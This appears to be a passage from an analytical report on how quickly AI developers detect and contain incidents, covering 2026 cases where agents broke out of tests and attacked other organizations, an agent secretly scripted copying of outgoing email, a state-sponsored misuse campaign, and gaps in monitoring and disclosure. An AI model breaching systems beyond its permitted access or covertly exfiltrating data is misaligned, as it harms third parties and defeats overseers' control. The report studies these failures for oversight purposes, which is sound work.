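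Three of the four incidents, those involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the internal model, became public in a single announcement on 30 July. They happened in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so about three months could have passed before the oldest was disclosed. These dates don't show when Anthropic noticed the incidents or when it told the organizations concerned.

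A testing error at Meta similarly gave one of its models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on this and the other cases: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose.

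Martin's diagnosis fits AISI well but OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's monitors had produced two alerts before the July attack began. More monitoring would have shortened the silence from 8 to 19 July, but it wouldn't have changed the 27 June decision.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a milder event from a few weeks earlier. After its working context was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist hidden commands, but isn't sure. The event is a good model for a seeded test because there was no harm to contain. Organizers could plant a similar script and see whether anyone finds it before it is scheduled to run.

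### How the misuse case differs

The only case of deliberate misuse in the table is the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

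Anthropic's ten days and AISI's hour reflect different jobs. AISI owned every run and could end them all at once. Anthropic had to find the attackers' accounts among those of ordinary customers, and each ban could alert the attackers, who could then open new ones. Stopping everything would have ended the campaign but also cut off all of Anthropic's other users.

Anthropic's report doesn't give the start of the campaign or the time of each ban, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total exposure or tell whether it banned the most dangerous accounts in the first hour or the last. A future report could fill these gaps by listing when harmful use of each account began, when a monitor flagged it and when access ended.

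A single case is far too little evidence to set a response-time target for misuse, but it suggests that developers should measure how long they take to contain a whole campaign as well as each account. A company could suspend each account within 15 minutes of finding it and still need ten days to find all the accounts in a campaign.

### Biological and physical cases

None of the five timed cases involves a pathogen or a machine. The alleged ricin plot in India can't fill this gap because AI's role in it is unconfirmed, so there is no clear point from which to measure an AI developer's response time.

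The Tumbler Ridge shooting is closer, because OpenAI had a warning and failed to escalate it to the police, but the attack did not involve a pathogen or a machine controlled by an AI system.

In one physical incident with known dates, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, and California suspended the company's permits 22 days later, on 24 October. The state's regulator said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging at first. A missing fact can therefore delay a decision about a whole fleet. The car itself stopped within seconds, so a single response time for the incident would have been of little use.

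### The incidents nobody counts

The table can include only incidents that somebody discovered and then disclosed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose monitors find six of ten incidents, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 days, and never find the other four. The median time to detect is 4 days for the six known incidents, but 10 days for all ten, because the four undetected ones count as longer than 12 days.

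Disclosure can also push the figures the other way. A company is more likely to publish a long account of a breach that hurt somebody else than of an alert that staff resolved in four minutes. The fast successes stay private, and so do some of the failures. We can't correct the average without knowing how many of each go unreported.

Published incident counts vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, according to Hindustan Times. METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two organizations evidently count different things. Reports also rise when more people look for incidents, so the August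 peak may partly reflect attention after the Hugging Face incident.

Searching old records can reveal incidents that no alert caught. After the July attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs and learned what its agents had been doing during training. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for the same reason. Any company could repeat this search every few months and publish what share of the incidents it found had triggered an alert at the time. That share would be a better measure of its tripwires than response times, which cover only the incidents it noticed.

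Companies have reasons not to look too closely for incidents. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. Prosecution might make companies more careful with their tests, but it might also make them say less about what went wrong, unless the law required them to report it.

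The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also felt this pressure. They write that they knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR has since asked companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

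OpenAI has still published more about its failure than most companies would, including the June decision that reflects badly on it. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions might help explain why the agents went so far, and would be useful to anyone who wants to recreate the conditions of 8 July in a drill and time what happens next.
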